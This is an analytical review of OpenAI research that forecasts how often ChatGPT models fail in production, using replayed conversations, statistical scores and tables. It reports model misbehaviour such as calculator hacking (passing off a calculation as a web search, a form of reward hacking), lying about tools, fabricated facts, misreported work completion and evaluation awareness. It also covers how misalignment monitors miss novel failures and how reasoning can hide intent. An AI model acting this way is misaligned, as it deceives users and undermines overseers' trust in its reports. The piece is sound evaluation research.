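If a failure truly occurs in a fraction *r* of turns, the grader catches a share *s* of those cases, and it wrongly flags a share *a* of harmless answers, then the measured rate is

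*m* = *sr* + *a*(1 − *r*)

When failures are rare, even a tiny *a* can distort the measured rate. Suppose the true rate is 5 in 100,000 and the grader catches every case, but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. It will report about 15 cases per 100,000, ten of them false. If the next model doubles the true rate to 10, the grader will report about 20, an increase of only a third. A forecast could closely match the later measurement just because both include about ten false alarms per 100,000.

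OpenAI has published more detailed tests of a different grader, the monitor that looks for misalignment in its employees' coding agents. This monitor assigns each case a category and a severity level from 0 to 4, where level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In April 2026, OpenAI reported running the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that the company had labelled level 3. The monitor rated them level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time, or in 205 of 210 runs. It gave 63 transcripts that OpenAI considered borderline a rating of level 3 or higher only 69% of the time, but nearly always rated them at least level 2.

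The 97.6% is encouraging, but it comes from testing 21 transcripts ten times each, and those 210 results are not independent. Someone also had to notice these transcripts before anyone could label them, so the figure provides little information about failures that everyone overlooked.

OpenAI tested that weakness by taking transcripts whose category was known, removing all or nearly all mention of that category from the monitor's instructions, and running the monitor again. Of the cases that the monitor would put at level 3 with its full instructions, it still put 95% at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. That is a serious loss, because OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4. The monitor would probably register a new kind of severe misbehaviour, but may well rate it too low for reviewers to see. OpenAI said it was developing further stages to pass unusual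 cases from the lower levels up to reviewers.

The ChatGPT graders have a simpler task because each checks for one defined failure. Searching for unknown failures is more like the monitor's task when it had no instructions, which is when it performed worst.

### Failures that show only in the reasoning

To label misaligned behaviour such as fabricated facts, the graders read the candidate model's full chain of thought. This works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. Williams and colleagues think it generally does today, but they warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip key steps or learn to obscure their intent. The check after release would not expose this problem, because the graders would find fewer fabrications both in the simulation and in production, even if the model were as dishonest as before.

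OpenAI therefore tests the reasoning separately. On average, a monitor could infer about as much from GPT-5.5's reasoning as from that of earlier GPT-5 models, but OpenAI found a real decline on some health questions. In one test, the model had access to a patient's guess about the diagnosis. The guess made GPT-5.5 more likely to choose that diagnosis, but its reasoning discussed the guess warily and did not visibly cite it as evidence, so a monitor would reasonably have concluded that the guess had no influence.

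Other results suggest that models are bad at deliberately disguising their reasoning. When OpenAI told GPT-5.5 to shape its chain of thought, for example by avoiding certain words, the model succeeded in only 0.2% of chains 50,000 characters long, compared with 0.3% for GPT-5.4. That makes deliberate concealment less of a worry for now, but the health example involved no instruction to hide anything.

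Researchers outside OpenAI usually can't see its models' reasoning, so the company measured how much this reduces forecast accuracy. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. For misaligned behaviour, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 3.6 when the grader could read the reasoning and 4.0 when it couldn't. The effect varied widely between types of failure. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled without the reasoning, because an answer that sounds confident looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

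### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, introduced a failure that earlier lists did not contain. The model used its browser tool to do a calculation and then behaved as if it had searched the web. Users who believed it had might trust the answer too much. The GPT-5.4 system card lists this behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", among the forms of deception found in GPT-5.1.

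OpenAI classes calculator hacking as *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the training was meant to reward. Calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the GPT-5.1 data.

Williams and colleagues later applied their automated audit to a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. The old conversations did not need to contain examples of this behaviour, because GPT-5.1 produced it when writing the new answers. Sheahan and Carroll confirmed this by having GPT-5.1 continue WildChat conversations that were all at least a year older than the model. Calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in actual use.

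This is only one success, on an easy case. An audit that catches a third of new failures would pass a single test like this a third of the time. The failure was also common, so the audit had many chances to detect it, and OpenAI already knew about the failure when it ran the test. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence, based on one relatively prevalent behaviour.

The researchers describe calculator hacking as the only significant new misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT traffic, so another failure that both the audit and everyone at OpenAI overlooked would not be recorded as a miss. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. To draw a conclusion from that, the researchers had to assume that the audit catches every new kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The experiment with the coding monitor gives reason to doubt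 such an assumption, although it tested a different system.

An audit before release also lacks one of the best clues, which is how users react. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses this clue to find unknown failures in real traffic. Language models search for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

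In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, but the request could have meant either certain cells or entire rows. The model wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data had gone. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without that complaint. A replay stops at the model's answer, so an auditor would have to recognise the danger in the code itself.

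More capable models may narrow this gap. In Sheahan's tests, GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's older o3 model at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than the even older o1. But those tests included the user's reactions, so they don't show how much a better model would improve an audit that has only the answers.

### Replaying conversations with other developers' models

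OpenAI ran all of these replays of private traffic on its own models, using its own users' conversations. Developers can't share such conversations with one another, so OpenAI can't run the same test on a model from Anthropic or Google.

To get around this, Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, including OpenAI. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check each answer for any behaviour it classified as misaligned, rather than for the failures on OpenAI's list, because companies differ on what content is acceptable. They then ranked the models by how often it flagged their answers.

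Sheahan and Carroll compared this ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing test scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri looks for high-stakes misbehaviour in long, staged conversations, while most of the WildChat sample was brief, everyday chats. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary conversations also behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as overconfidence and poor judgement about when to refuse. They don't know which explanation is right.

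The model judging OpenAI's competitors was itself an OpenAI model, and the researchers acknowledged that it might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order. The order therefore doesn't come from a quirk of one judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

The exercise ranks models, but OpenAI has no production rates from the other three developers to compare the results with. To make a checkable forecast, each developer would have to replay its own users' conversations and publish both the forecast and the rates it measured after release.

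## How the forecast for GPT-5.4 compared with what happened

OpenAI used its own users' conversations to simulate the deployment of GPT-5.4 and forecast how often it would fail. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two of the rates OpenAI later measured. But overall they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail at the same rate as GPT-5.2.

### Three versions of the forecast

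Researchers *preregister* a study by filing their predictions and planned analysis before seeing the results, so that they can't adjust either to fit. On 6 March 2026, Williams and colleagues used the Open Science Framework, a public service for such records, to preregister a predicted rate for each of the 20 failures.

The researchers describe this as before the release of GPT-5.4. However, OpenAI dated the model's system card 5 March, and *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same day as the release date. The researchers' measurement window was due to open seven days after deployment and opened on 12 March, which also suggests a release on the 5th. Perhaps the two dates come from different time zones. The discrepancy hardly matters for the test, because the conversations that would decide the outcome hadn't happened yet.

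After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic, ran it again and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They kept the same list of failures, measurement window, hypotheses and scoring rule. The window had closed on 26 March, but they report that nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April. They therefore made the new forecasts without knowing the results, but too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. OpenAI had also been running the model for six weeks by then, and what it had learned in that time could have influenced the changes to the simulation even if nobody had seen the results.

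When the researchers did look, they found two mistakes in the figures for the methods they were comparing with their own. A programming error had made the estimates from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been. The researchers had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. Both mistakes made deployment simulation look better by comparison. The researchers corrected them and published the test results for all three versions.

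### The two rival forecasts

The main hypothesis was that deployment simulation would predict GPT-5.4's failure rates more accurately than a *no-change forecast*, which assumes that each failure will occur at the rate measured for GPT-5.2. A developer that already measures production rates can make this forecast without extra work, so a replay of hundreds of thousands of conversations ought to improve on it.

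The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat estimates from Challenging Prompts. The researchers first had to convert test scores into rates. For each category, let *x* be the share of test conversations that a model failed and *q* its production rate. They fitted the line

log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

to three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then used it to estimate the production rate from GPT-5.4's test score. They could do this for nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content. They had no Challenging Prompts scores for mental health or emotional reliance, or for any of the misaligned behaviours.

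Three points are very few for fitting a line, and some of the lines make little sense. The earlier models that failed more of the test on sexual content produced less of it in real use, so that line slopes downwards. GPT-5.4 failed the test more often than any of them, so the line gave a low estimate of 53.9 cases per 100,000 turns, compared with a measured rate of 110.2. For extremism, the three earlier models failed no test conversations, so their scores couldn't explain why their production rates differed.

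The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of turns. The audit of real conversations found none, though it may have missed some.

### Scoring a forecast of a rare failure

Williams and colleagues mostly describe accuracy by *multiplicative error*, which is the larger of the forecast and measured rates divided by the smaller. If the measured rate is 20, forecasts of 10 and 40 are both wrong by a factor of two, written 2×. The researchers add half a case to every count, which statisticians call *Jeffreys smoothing*.

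The formal tests use a different score, the *negative log-likelihood*. If a forecast gives each turn a probability *p* of containing the failure, and the graders then find *K* failures in *N* turns, the score per turn is

*L*(*p*) = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better. Each failure adds to the score, especially if the forecast rate was low. Each harmless turn also adds a little, and adds more when the forecast rate was higher. Forecasting the true rate gives the best expected score, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating or playing down what they believe. A forecast of zero would get an infinitely bad score after a single failure, which is another reason for the smoothing.

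Calculator hacking, in which a model passes off a calculation as a web search, makes a good worked example. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, the no-change forecast was 11.0, and the measured rate was 35.2. When rates are this low, the difference between the two scores over 100,000 turns is almost exactly

35.2 × ln(11.0 / 1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0 = 65.7 − 9.3 = 56.4

The 65.7 is the penalty for making these failures seem 6.5 times less likely than the no-change forecast did. The 9.3 is a small credit, because a lower forecast fits the many harmless turns slightly better. The result is positive, so the simulation did worse. Williams and colleagues get 57.0 from unrounded rates. (They print the difference per turn, as 0.00057, but differences over 100,000 turns are easier to read.)

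The penalty for a given multiplicative error is proportional to how common the failure is. A 2× error on a failure that occurs 300 times in 100,000 turns carries a hundred times the penalty of the same error on one that occurs three times. This fits oddly with the researchers' statement that they care more about large multiplicative errors than about absolute ones. The comparison with the no-change forecast therefore depends largely on a few common kinds of dishonesty.

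### Forecast and outcome for 20 failures

The table gives rates per 100,000 turns, using the April forecasts and the corrected figures for GPT-5.2. The last column is the difference in score over 100,000 turns, which is negative where the simulation beat the no-change forecast.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 measured | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 measured | Simulation wrong by | No change wrong by | Score difference |
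|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× | −97.4 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× | −10.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× | −6.0 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2× | 4.7× | −4.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× | −1.9 |
| Claims background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5× | 1.9× | −1.6 |
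| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× | −1.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× | −0.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6× | 1.7× | −0.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1× | 1.2× | −0.1 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2× | 1.2× | −0.01 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× | 1.4× | +0.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7× | 1.5× | +0.2 |
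| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1× | 1.0× | +0.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× | +3.4 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× | 1.4× | +6.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× | +7.6 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× | 1.0× | +13.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× | +57.0 |
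| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× | +99.6 |

For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the measured rate. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across all its forecasts. Williams and colleagues also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across the three models, the 60 pairs of forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

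But the no-change forecast, which uses GPT-5.2's old rates, does nearly as well on the same measures. For GPT-5.4, its median error is also about 1.5×, and 13 of its 20 predictions are within a factor of two. Across the 20 rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88, and the no-change forecasts at about 0.87. These high correlations are weak evidence of accuracy, because some failures are always far more common than others, and any forecast that gets this broad order right will correlate highly with the outcomes.

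On the preregistered test, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, by 3.2 per 100,000 turns. If the two methods were equally good, each difference in the last column could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the researchers calculated the average for every possible combination of signs. In 66% of the combinations, the simulation did at least as well as it actually had (*p* = 0.66). They concluded that the result does not support their main hypothesis.

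That doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, because the test is weak. Lying about tools, fabricated facts and calculator hacking are so much larger than the other categories that they nearly determine the average by themselves. Even if the simulation had done better on all three, about one in eight combinations of signs would also have put it ahead on all three. The result could have reached the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05 only if the other 17 categories had also tended to favor the simulation.

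The simulation's worst miss was calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. The largest error of the no-change forecast was about 5×, for extremism. Chance in the sampling doesn't explain the calculator hacking miss. If the researchers replayed all of their roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the grader flagged about three answers to give the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000, and it would have flagged about 70 at the measured rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

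All five forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low, which is also worrying. Overestimating failures may delay a good model or lead to a needless investigation, but underestimating them may lead a developer to release a model that it would otherwise have fixed.

Williams and colleagues give two reasons why their simulation did poorly against the no-change forecast. GPT-5.4 failed about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes assuming no change hard to beat. They also think their simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when little has changed. The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the measured rate changed by at least 1.5×, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

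OpenAI argues that the categories with large changes matter most, which is reasonable because a developer needs warning of them. But splitting the results this way favours the simulation in one group and the no-change forecast in the other. A no-change forecast is necessarily wrong by at least 1.5× on every failure whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, so even a poor method could often beat it in that group and then often lose to it in the group where rates changed little.

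### Lying about tools and fabricated facts

The simulation's best and worst results against the no-change forecast almost cancel out. Both concern dishonesty common enough for many users to encounter.

The strongest evidence for the method is its forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools, for example by inventing a search result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65.0 of every 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast that the rate would triple to 198.2, and the measured rate was 206.8. GPT-5.2's record gave no reason to expect such a jump, and Challenging Prompts doesn't cover this failure. The forecast would have accurately warned a developer before release, and the developer could have read the flagged answers to see what was going wrong.

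The simulation forecast that the rate of fabricated facts would fall from 267.7 to 127.2, but it rose to 322.3. A developer that trusted this forecast would have expected GPT-5.4 to make things up about half as often as its predecessor, when it did so about a fifth more often.

Before release, a developer would have had no obvious reason to believe the first forecast and doubt the second. Both predicted a large change in a common failure, so small samples weren't a problem, and both came from graders with access to the model's chain of thought.

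The copying error also concerned fabricated facts. With the wrong rate of 74 for GPT-5.2, the no-change forecast looked much too low, and the simulation appeared to beat it in this category by about 121 points. With the right rate, the simulation does worse than that forecast by about 100 points. That one number explains why the simulation seemed to be ahead on average in the April result but is slightly behind in the final one. The researchers deserve credit for reporting a correction that overturned their main result, though the correction also shows how little evidence there was for that result.

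### The comparison with Challenging Prompts

The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, with the better score in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). The next table gives the results of both tests for each version of the forecasts. The average differences are over 100,000 turns, and negative numbers again favour the simulation.

| Version | Beat no change in | Average difference | *p* | Beat Challenging Prompts in | Average difference | *p* |
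|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| Filed 20 April | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The researchers warn against treating the final *p* of 0.047 as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcome. The *p* of 0.006 comes from forecasts fixed in advance, but the estimates they were compared with had been spoiled by a programming error. The March forecasts, the closest to the release decision, didn't reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

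It also matters where the advantage comes from. Non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism supply about 97% of it. In each of these, the fitted line gave a bad estimate:

| Category | Simulation | Challenging Prompts estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 passed every test conversation on non-violent wrongdoing, which none of the three earlier models had done. Its score was therefore well outside the range used to fit the line, and the line predicted a rate close to zero. Each method was more accurate in three of the other six categories, and their total scores were close.

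The test supports the fairly narrow conclusion that replaying ordinary conversations predicts how often a behavior will occur in production better than extrapolating from three earlier scores on a test of difficult conversations. OpenAI didn't design Challenging Prompts to predict rates, and a better way of converting its scores might have narrowed the gap.

### Where the 92% comes from

The best-known result is on the simpler question of whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues report that deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated both figures but did not mention the no-change forecast or the 21× miss. It also gave the figures just after introducing the 20 categories of failure, although the 92%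 covers only the nine categories that have Challenging Prompts scores. Across all 20, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, the researchers compared the simulated rate for the new model with a simulated rate for the old one. If the simulation underestimates both rates by the same factor, the error doesn't affect this comparison, though it would affect a forecast of the rate itself.

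The 92% stands for 12 correct directions out of 13. It combines three releases and leaves out every category whose measured rate changed by less than 1.5×. Broken down by release, the results are:

| New model | Large changes: simulation | Large changes: Challenging Prompts | All changes: simulation | All changes: Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
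| GPT-5.2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Total | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Only the row for GPT-5.4 comes from forecasts made without knowledge of the outcome. Four correct directions out of four is a good result, but random guessing would achieve it one time in 16. With small changes included, the simulation and Challenging Prompts both got seven out of nine directions right for GPT-5.4.

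For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted a fall in all nine categories, and six fell. Simply expecting the new model to be better would have given the same score. The simulation got the direction wrong for only one of the 13 large changes, and that was also in this release. It predicted less sexual content, but the measured rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns.

The scoring is somewhat harsh on Challenging Prompts. Three of its six errors on large changes are for extremism, where the old and new models both passed every test conversation. The test therefore predicted no direction, which the researchers counted as wrong. Giving no warning is a weakness, but it is different from predicting the wrong direction. Excluding these three ties, Challenging Prompts got the direction right for 7 out of 10 large changes.

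A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by at least 1.5×, only which ones the simulation predicts will change that much. On the published rates for the same nine categories and three releases, the simulation predicted 12 such changes and got the direction of 10 right. That result is still useful, and this measure is closer to what a developer wants to know. But some predicted changes were much too large. For GPT-5.2, for example, the simulation forecast that the rate of unsafe answers about self-harm would fall by more than 80%, but it fell by about 10%.

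The forecasts that OpenAI published at release were worse at predicting the direction of change. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 gives forecasts for the eleven kinds of disallowed content. Relative to the card's rates for GPT-5.2, it forecast less hate, less sexual content involving minors, more violent wrongdoing and slightly more extremism. Of the nine categories with Challenging Prompts scores, these are the four in which Williams and colleagues later measured a large change, and only extremism moved in the forecast direction. After the April revision, the simulation got all four directions right. The comparison is rough because the card and the later paper also give different rates for GPT-5.2. The rate for hate, for example, is 27.1 per 100,000 in the card and 17.8 in the paper. Still, a software change raised the number of correct directions from one to four, so the method is sensitive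 to details that a developer may not have settled by release.

OpenAI concluded in the card that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to bring very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behaviour. Its later measurements showed that the rate of hateful content doubled, and that lying about tools and calculator hacking each more than tripled. Encouragement of emotional reliance rose two and a half times, although the results in the card had indicated a fall. All the rates remained well below 1% of turns, so whether the increases were "very significant" is a matter of judgement, but OpenAI had no clear warning of them from the pilot before the release.

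The same graders also labelled the answers from before and after release, so if the answers changed in a way the graders can't recognise, a forecast that got the direction wrong could look correct.

### What caused the errors

To find out how much of the error came from prefix shift and how much from poor environment fidelity, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This gave them three comparisons, which fit together because

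*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

In other words, the error in the forecast is the error from the conversations multiplied by the error from the environment.

Williams and colleagues expected the change in conversations to matter more than it did. They found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, their worst forecast would have been wrong by only about 2.5×. The change in conversations can therefore explain a factor of no more than about 2.5 in the 21× miss on calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. That makes sense because calculator hacking is the misuse of a browser tool. If the tool is missing from the simulation, or works differently there, GPT-5.4 may have less opportunity or reason to misuse it.

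The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated GPT-5.4's simulated answers with different software from what serves ChatGPT. They report that they have since fixed this. Tools that depend on the changing outside world, such as web search, are a harder problem.

OpenAI considers the finding good news because it expects improving its simulation to be easier than predicting how people's use of a model will change. That is plausible, and the 2.5× figure suggests that much better forecasts are possible. But the figure is an estimate of what a perfect simulation would have achieved, and nobody has run one. It also comes from consecutive models in one series, whose users may not have changed their habits much between December and March.

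A surprising forecast is hard to act on until the environment is reliable. OpenAI points out that when a method is known to make occasional large errors, a predicted jump in some failure may be real or may be a fault in the simulation. Telling which it is requires conversations from the new model that are available only after release.

A developer can run a similar check earlier by simulating the old model, whose production rate it already knows. The simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 turns, while its measured rate was 56.0. Correcting GPT-5.4's harassment forecast by the same factor raises it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the measured 63.4. This kind of correction also improves the forecasts for hate, self-harm and violence, but it worsens the one for non-violent wrongdoing, lowering it from 12.0 to about 8 when the measured rate was 11.4. The simulation's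 bias evidently differs from one model to the next, so a developer can't remove it just by measuring it on the old model.

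## When the replayed conversations differ from future use

OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's failures by replaying conversations people had with GPT-5.2 in December and January, then measured its actual failures in conversations from mid-March. The difference between these two sets of conversations is called prefix shift, and better simulation software can't remove it. It hurt the GPT-5.4 forecast less than the researchers expected, but it is a bigger problem for outsiders, who can replay only public conversations, which are often years old.

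### Why conversations change

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to over 70% in June 2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. A better model may widen what people ask for. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual users over time and found that their topics became steadily more varied, especially after the release of GPT-4o. They also began to raise more sensitive subjects, such as health and mental health. The new model may not have been the cause, since these users had also had longer to get used to ChatGPT. Either way, a replay of their earlier conversations would have contained too few about mental health, and would probably have underestimated how often the model gave these users unsafe answers.

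What people use language models for also varies with the day of the week and the time of year. Personal matters made up about 35% of conversations with Claude on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anthropic's usage data. On 14 April, just before the US tax deadline, people asked about tax eight times as often as on an average day in May. OpenAI's replay for GPT-5.4 included conversations from Christmas and New Year, but the two weeks in March used to determine the outcome had no comparable holiday.

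Williams and colleagues also say future use may differ from the replayed conversations because of news events and product changes, such as new *connectors*, which link ChatGPT to outside services. They point out that a new privacy rule could change which conversations the developer may replay, even if people's habits stayed the same.

### Answers that the old model wrote

The prefixes contain GPT-5.2's earlier answers, and a model's next answer depends partly on the ones before it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2. In one conversation, a user asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for code that used another method, t-SNE. The model wrote correct t-SNE code when its earlier answer was left out, but when that answer was included, it copied a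 setting from the UMAP code that caused a bug.

Two other experiments support this. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed recorded user messages after replacing the model's earlier answers with neutral text. The neutral text changed the later results even when it was as long as the original answers, but the direction and size of the effect varied between models and tasks. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 sometimes answered the same question badly in one conversation and well in another.

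How much this distorts a forecast depends on how strongly a failure carries over. Let *a* be the rate at which the new model fails when no earlier answer contains the failure, *b* the rate when one does, and *π* the share of prefixes that already contain it. The overall rate is

*r* = *a* + *π*(*b* − *a*)

Suppose *a*, the new model's failure rate when the prefix contains no earlier failure, is 100 per 100,000 turns. Suppose also that the failure appears in 100 of every 100,000 prefixes from the old model and 300 of every 100,000 from the new one. If an earlier failure gives the next answer a 50% chance of failing too, the replay predicts about 150 failures per 100,000 turns, while the real rate is about 250. If that chance is only 5%, the two rates are about 105 and 115. A replay will therefore tend to underestimate a failure that is becoming more common, but not by much unless an earlier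 failure makes another much more likely.

Differences in the earlier answers also matter less when users change the subject, and they don't arise for an opening message. Huang and colleagues estimated that 36.4% of user messages in multi-turn conversations could be answered without reading anything that came before.

### How recent the conversations should be

Prefix shift changed GPT-5.4's simulated rate for any one failure by at most a factor of about 2.5. This includes the effects of both changes in what users asked and GPT-5.2's earlier answers.

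The developer can try to reduce this error by choosing prefixes from the right period. A long period covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal differences, but the latest weeks should be closest to how people will use the new model. Williams and colleagues chose long periods for their forecasts but later suspected that recent data would have been better.

Their reason is that failure rates varied a lot while a single model was in use. Williams and colleagues compared how much each failure's weekly rate varied during one model's deployment with how much the rate changed from that model to the next. For the median failure, the variation within a deployment was larger. But the largest changes came between models, and those are the ones a developer most needs to predict. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment.

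Some of the weekly variation must be chance. The roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations cover a little over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week if they were spread evenly. A failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns would appear about three times a week. It could easily appear once in one week and five times in the next, even if neither the users nor the model changed. The researchers left out weeks with unusually small samples, which helps, but the weekly rates of rare failures would still be noisy.

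They also warn that OpenAI updated the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message, during these deployments. If OpenAI added a line telling the model to admit when it hasn't run a search, the model might lie about tools less often that week even though users were making the same requests. Newer prefixes wouldn't improve the forecast in that case, because the candidate model would run under its own instructions whichever week the prefix came from.

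It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that more recent conversations give better forecasts. OpenAI could test this by forecasting GPT-5.4's rates separately from December's prefixes and late January's, then comparing both forecasts with the rates it measured in March. ChatGPT has so much traffic that using only recent conversations need not mean using fewer.

### When a model can suddenly do more

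Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same product, and people could keep using each one much as they had used the last.

Suppose instead that the new model can buy things with the user's money. Users rarely or never asked for purchases in the old conversations, so the replay will include almost none. Even if the new model buys the wrong thing one time in ten, these mistakes will add almost nothing to the forecast.

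If the old traffic includes some conversations of a kind expected to become more common, the developer can give them more weight, much as Bottou and colleagues did with search pages at Bing. The developer would have to guess their share of future traffic, but it could try several guesses and see how much the forecast changes. If the old traffic has no such conversations, someone would have to write them, and the result would be a targeted evaluation, not based on a sample of real use.

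### Conversations from 2023

The most extreme test of prefix shift so far uses WildChat, the public collection of chats. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gathered it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering two chatbots on a public website, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, without asking users to create an account. About 76% of the conversations are with GPT-3.5.

The result is an unusual sample of chatbot use. In a sample of the English conversations, around 62% opened with a request for help with writing, often creative writing, and under 7% opened with a request about coding. Only about 41% of all conversations went beyond a single exchange. Automatic filters flagged more than 10% of user messages as toxic, and most of these were sexual. Some users pasted in jailbreaks they had found online, including one that 211 users sent a total of 3,903 times.

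WildChat's setting also differed from ChatGPT's. Ai2, the research institute that publishes the data, notes that GPT-4 sometimes called itself GPT-3 in WildChat but gave its version correctly on the ChatGPT website. Ai2 suspects that the website used a hidden system prompt.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last answer in 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the failure rates with those measured in ChatGPT. Using only last answers gives short conversations more weight than sampling from all user messages would. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× when they replayed recent private conversations. That is surprisingly good, given how old and unusual the WildChat data are.

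The averages hide some large errors, however, because they appear to be geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme values. The 20 errors in the GPT-5.4 forecast from private data have a geometric mean of about 1.75× but an ordinary average of about 2.6×, mainly because of the 21× miss on calculator hacking.

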